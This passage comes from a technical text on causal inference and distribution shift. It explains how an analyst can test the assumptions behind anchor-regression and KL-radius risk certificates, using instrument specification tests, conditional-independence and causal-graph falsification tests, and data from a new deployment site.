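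A rejection matters less for anchor regression than for estimating a causal effect, because the certificate at a given γ is still valid if the rejection is due to a direct effect of an anchor on $Y$. If it is due to nonlinearity, the certificate is in doubt.

With one instrument and one predictor, the J test cannot be used, because there is no second estimate to compare with the first. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann, 2025) offers a test for this case, which assumes that the error has mean zero at every value of the instrument. The test trains a machine-learning method, such as a random forest, on one part of the data to predict the two-stage least squares residuals from the instrument, then checks on the other part whether the predictions correlate with the residuals. It can generally detect a curved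 direct effect of temperature on $Y$, but not a linear one, because the estimated coefficient absorbs it. If the instrument is a label with only two values, every effect is linear, so this test cannot distinguish the two systems either.

### Mechanisms that should stay fixed

The effects between variables can also change, and we can check for this if we have several training batches. If the effects and the noise stay the same and the shift is constant within each batch, the within-batch covariance matrix of $X$ and $Y$ must be the same in every batch. In the two-gene system, if the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 0.5 instead of 1 in one batch, the covariance within that batch falls from 4 to 3 and the variance of $Y$ falls from 11 to 7.5. With 500 samples in each of two batches, the difference in covariance alone is about 2.8 standard errors.

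Unequal covariances show that something other than the means has changed, but it could be the noise rather than a causal effect. DRIG treats extra spread as part of the shift, so unequal covariances need not be a problem there.

For methods that shift one mechanism, the analyst has to check conditional distributions. In the test-ordering example, the distribution of the result given age, disease and test order should be the same at every hospital, which means the result is independent of the hospital given those three variables. Methods that search for invariant predictors use the same kind of test.

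Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of conditional independence can work without further assumptions if the variables it conditions on are continuous. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time when conditional independence is false. The result also applies to comparing a conditional distribution between two environments.

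Suppose patients with the same temperature, measured at ordinary precision, have different risks of sepsis at two hospitals. If the tenth decimal of each temperature happened to encode the hospital, anyone who knew the exact temperature would also know the hospital, so the hospital would add no information and conditional independence would hold. No test that works with ordinary precision could distinguish this case from a real difference between the hospitals. To rule it out, the analyst has to assume something, for instance that risk changes smoothly with temperature.

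The theorem does not apply if the conditioning variables take only a few values. An analyst can then compare the hospitals within each group, such as women with sepsis who had a test, and combine the results. Age can be divided into bands, but if patients in their seventies are mostly 78 at one hospital and mostly 71 at the other, the hospitals' results may differ even though the mechanism is the same.

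For continuous variables, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. To compare two hospitals, an analyst would predict the hospital label and the outcome separately from the conditioning variables, then test whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. The test is reliable if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than $1/n$, but it can still miss large differences between the hospitals. Suppose $Y$ rises by one per unit of $X$ at one hospital and falls by one at the other, and $X$ has mean zero and the same distribution at both. The residual correlation is positive for high values of $X$ and negative for low ones, so it averages to zero. Comparing the two slopes would reveal the reversal.

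Even a mechanism that passes all these tests at six hospitals may change at the seventh.

### Linearity

An analyst can check linearity within the range of the training data, provided there are enough environments. If the anchors move the system in only one direction, linearity implies that the mean of $Y$ changes in proportion to the change in the mean of $X$. Two batches always fit a straight line, so the check needs at least three. In the earlier example with $Y=X^2+\varepsilon_Y$, the batches at $-1$ and $1$ both had a mean outcome of 2, which is consistent with a horizontal line. A third batch at 0 would have a mean outcome of 1, which would refute linearity.

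No such check is possible beyond the range of the training data, which matters most for large γ.

### Falsifying a causal graph

Observational data can refute a causal graph only through its missing arrows, because each missing arrow makes some variables independent, possibly after conditioning on others. Pearl notes that if all the variables are observed, such data cannot refute a graph that connects every pair of them. The graph in the test-ordering example connects every pair, so any records from one hospital would fit it, even if the true causal order were different.

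An analyst could make the graph testable by leaving out the arrow from age to the test result. But the certificate doesn't require that arrow to be absent, so testing for its absence would provide little evidence about the assumptions the certificate depends on.

When a graph has missing arrows, real data usually contradict some of the implied independences. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, tested three graphs that researchers treat as roughly correct. The data violated 8 percent of the implied independences for a protein network, 50 percent for a small graph of car characteristics and 22 percent for a cloud application. Some violations may come from unreliable tests or hidden causes, so a raw count is hard to interpret.

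Eulig and colleagues compare the count with those of graphs that have the same arrows but randomly shuffled variable names. All three graphs were significantly better than random by this measure. They call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)". They also measure how many of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original. If every pair of variables is connected, all of them do, so the test cannot distinguish the original from the shuffled graphs.

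One wrong arrow in the graph can make a certificate fail, so requiring only that the graph be better than random is a weak check. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test the stronger claim that a given graph is the true one, and a single abnormal observation can be enough for the test. They assume that the abnormal event changed one or a few mechanisms, much as the shift sets for single mechanisms do. If the graph is correct, every variable whose mechanism did not change should look ordinary given its direct causes.

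The test turns each of these variables into a p-value, the probability of a value at least as extreme given its causes. Suppose three variables should have been unaffected, with p-values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001. If the graph is right, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. The sum of their negative logarithms is $S=8.52$, and the probability of a sum at least this large is

$$e^{-S}\Big(1+S+\frac{S^2}{2}\Big)\approx0.009.$$

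The analyst rejects the graph at the usual 5 percent level. The calculation requires knowing which mechanisms changed, or at least an upper limit on how many did. It also assumes that the analyst didn't pick the observation because it looked abnormal, since that would bias the p-values.

Orchard and colleagues applied versions of the test to two real systems. The first was an online shop built from many small services. Engineers often take the map of which service calls which, reverse its arrows, and use the result as a causal graph. This graph had done better than random in the permutation test, but the new tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and under high traffic they rejected it for almost every anomaly. The second system was a laboratory device with a well-understood light source and sensors, and the tests rejected its graph no more often than expected by chance.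 The tests mainly detect certain errors, such as a reversed arrow or a missing cause behind an abnormal value, so a graph they don't reject may still be wrong in other ways.

Experiments can refute a graph more directly. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) works out when experimental measurements are enough to reject one. In one example, the experimenter measures subjects, increases their caffeine intake and checks for a change that the graph rules out. Repeating this for other pairs of variables gives a systematic search for counterexamples.

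### What cases from the new site can show

The claim that future shifts keep to the stated directions and size concerns the future, so training data cannot test it. Deployment data can, and some of the checks do not need outcomes. Let $\mu_e$ be the mean of $X$ in training environment $e$, measured from the overall mean, let $w_e$ be the environment's share of the data, and define

$$S=\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e\mu_e^\top.$$

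A shift $v$ changes the mean of $X$ by $m=Fv$, where $F$ contains the rows of $(I-B)^{-1}$ that belong to $X$. Multiplying the bound on $vv^\top$ in the anchor theorem by $F$ on the left and $F^\top$ on the right gives

$$mm^\top\preceq\gamma S.$$

So $m$ must lie in the span of the training means and satisfy $m^\top S^{+}m\le\gamma$, where $S^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $S$. The analyst can check both conditions using only the new site's features.

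In the system with genes $X$ and $G$, training batches shifted $X$ by one unit in either direction and never shifted $G$. If a new batch has a mean of 3 for $X$ and 0 for $G$, any γ below 9 is too small. If its mean for $G$ is 0.4, no γ is large enough. With 100 new samples, the standard error of that mean is 0.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the 0.4.

The span condition will usually fail. The means of the six core intensive-care databases span at most five directions, while the models use between 100 and 200 features. A new hospital's mean would lie exactly in that span only by coincidence, so with enough patients an analyst could refute the condition at almost any hospital. The analyst would learn more by measuring how far the new mean lies outside the span and checking whether the predictor gives much weight to the features responsible.

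The bound that Kostin and colleagues derive from the second moments of $X$ at the new site is loose, because those moments also include ordinary noise. For a new batch of the two-gene system with a shift of 1.8 in $X$, the second moment is 5.24. Subtracting the within-batch variance of 2 leaves 3.24, the actual squared shift. But shifts of the target or of hidden variables, which their model excludes, limit what can be learned from the features.

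The table shows three changes in the two-gene system and the risk of the γ = 5 predictor, computed from the equations.

| Change in the new batch | New mean of $X$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ shifts by 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.28 |
| $H$ shifts by 1.8 | 1.8 | 13.54 |
| $H$ shifts by 1.8 and $X$ by −1.8 | 0 | 16.98 |

The first two changes produce the same distribution of $X$. The third has the highest risk, but its $X$ looks like that of an unshifted batch. A shift of $Y$ alone cannot be detected from $X$ either if $Y$ does not affect any of the features.

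With only ten outcomes, the laboratory could easily tell the two changes apart. The mean residual is −0.51 after the first change and 3.09 after the second, with a standard error of about 0.63 for ten outcomes.

Features are sometimes more informative because some mechanisms stay fixed. In the testing example that Thams and colleagues solved by hand, half the patients are sick, and test results average 0.5 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy. The average result therefore shows how many of the tested patients are sick, which the overall testing rate did not. If results average −0.04 at a new hospital, 46 percent of the tested patients are sick. If the hospital tests half its patients, its doctors must be testing 46 percent of the sick and 54 percent of the healthy. The hospital can compare these rates with the stated limits before it has any diagnoses.

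This inference assumes that the prevalence of disease and the meaning of a test result have not changed. If the new laboratory's equipment reads 0.27 too low, the same results could come from a hospital that tests 73 percent of the sick and 27 percent of the healthy, as in training.

### Checking a radius

Features from the new site can also show that a radius is too small. Ignoring some variables never increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, so the divergence in the features alone, or in any summary of them, is a lower bound on the full divergence. For example, if 10 percent of the old hospital's patients were over 80 and 30 percent of the new hospital's are, the full divergence is at least 0.15. Orchard and colleagues use a sharper form of this principle, the data processing inequality, to show how outliers weaken as they pass from cause to effect.

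In the two-gene system with a standard normal $A$, a new batch where $X$ has a mean of 3 has a divergence of at least 1.54 from the training distribution, which rules out the radius of 1.195 from the earlier comparison. But features alone cannot confirm a radius. Under the third change in the table, the distribution of $X$ diverges from the training distribution by only 0.04, while the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ diverges by 1.84. An analyst who sees only $X$ would have no reason to doubt a radius of 1.195 or a γ of 5, although both are wrong for this change.

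The argument for the radius is that it can fail in fewer ways. If the new distribution lies within the radius, the bound holds whatever caused the change, without assuming linearity, exogeneity or a causal graph. A ball of radius 1.84 around the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ includes even the invisible change, and its bound for the γ = 5 predictor is 26.9, compared with an actual risk of 16.98. A structural certificate can fail if any one of several assumptions is false, and the calculations can then give an analyst false confidence in a bound that doesn't apply. If the analyst gives each of four assumptions a 90 percent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is only 66 percent.

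But nobody has a comparable basis for saying how likely a shift is to stay within the radius. A clinician can explain why a new testing policy will not change patients' ages, and a laboratory can randomise its samples or run controls. No similar argument shows that a new hospital's data will lie within 1.195 nats of an old one's. An analyst can choose a larger radius to be safer, but the bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

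A failed structural test is also more informative than a refuted radius, which shows only that a larger radius is needed. If the new batch has shifted $G$, the laboratory knows which gene to vary in its next experiment. If two instruments give different estimates, the analyst can investigate how each affects the outcome.

The causal assumption is therefore easier to check than the radius where it concerns how the data arose, because an analyst can test parts of it and can sometimes ensure others through the study design. But it doesn't make the size or direction of the next shift any easier to check. Features from the new site can refute a choice of γ or radius but cannot confirm it.
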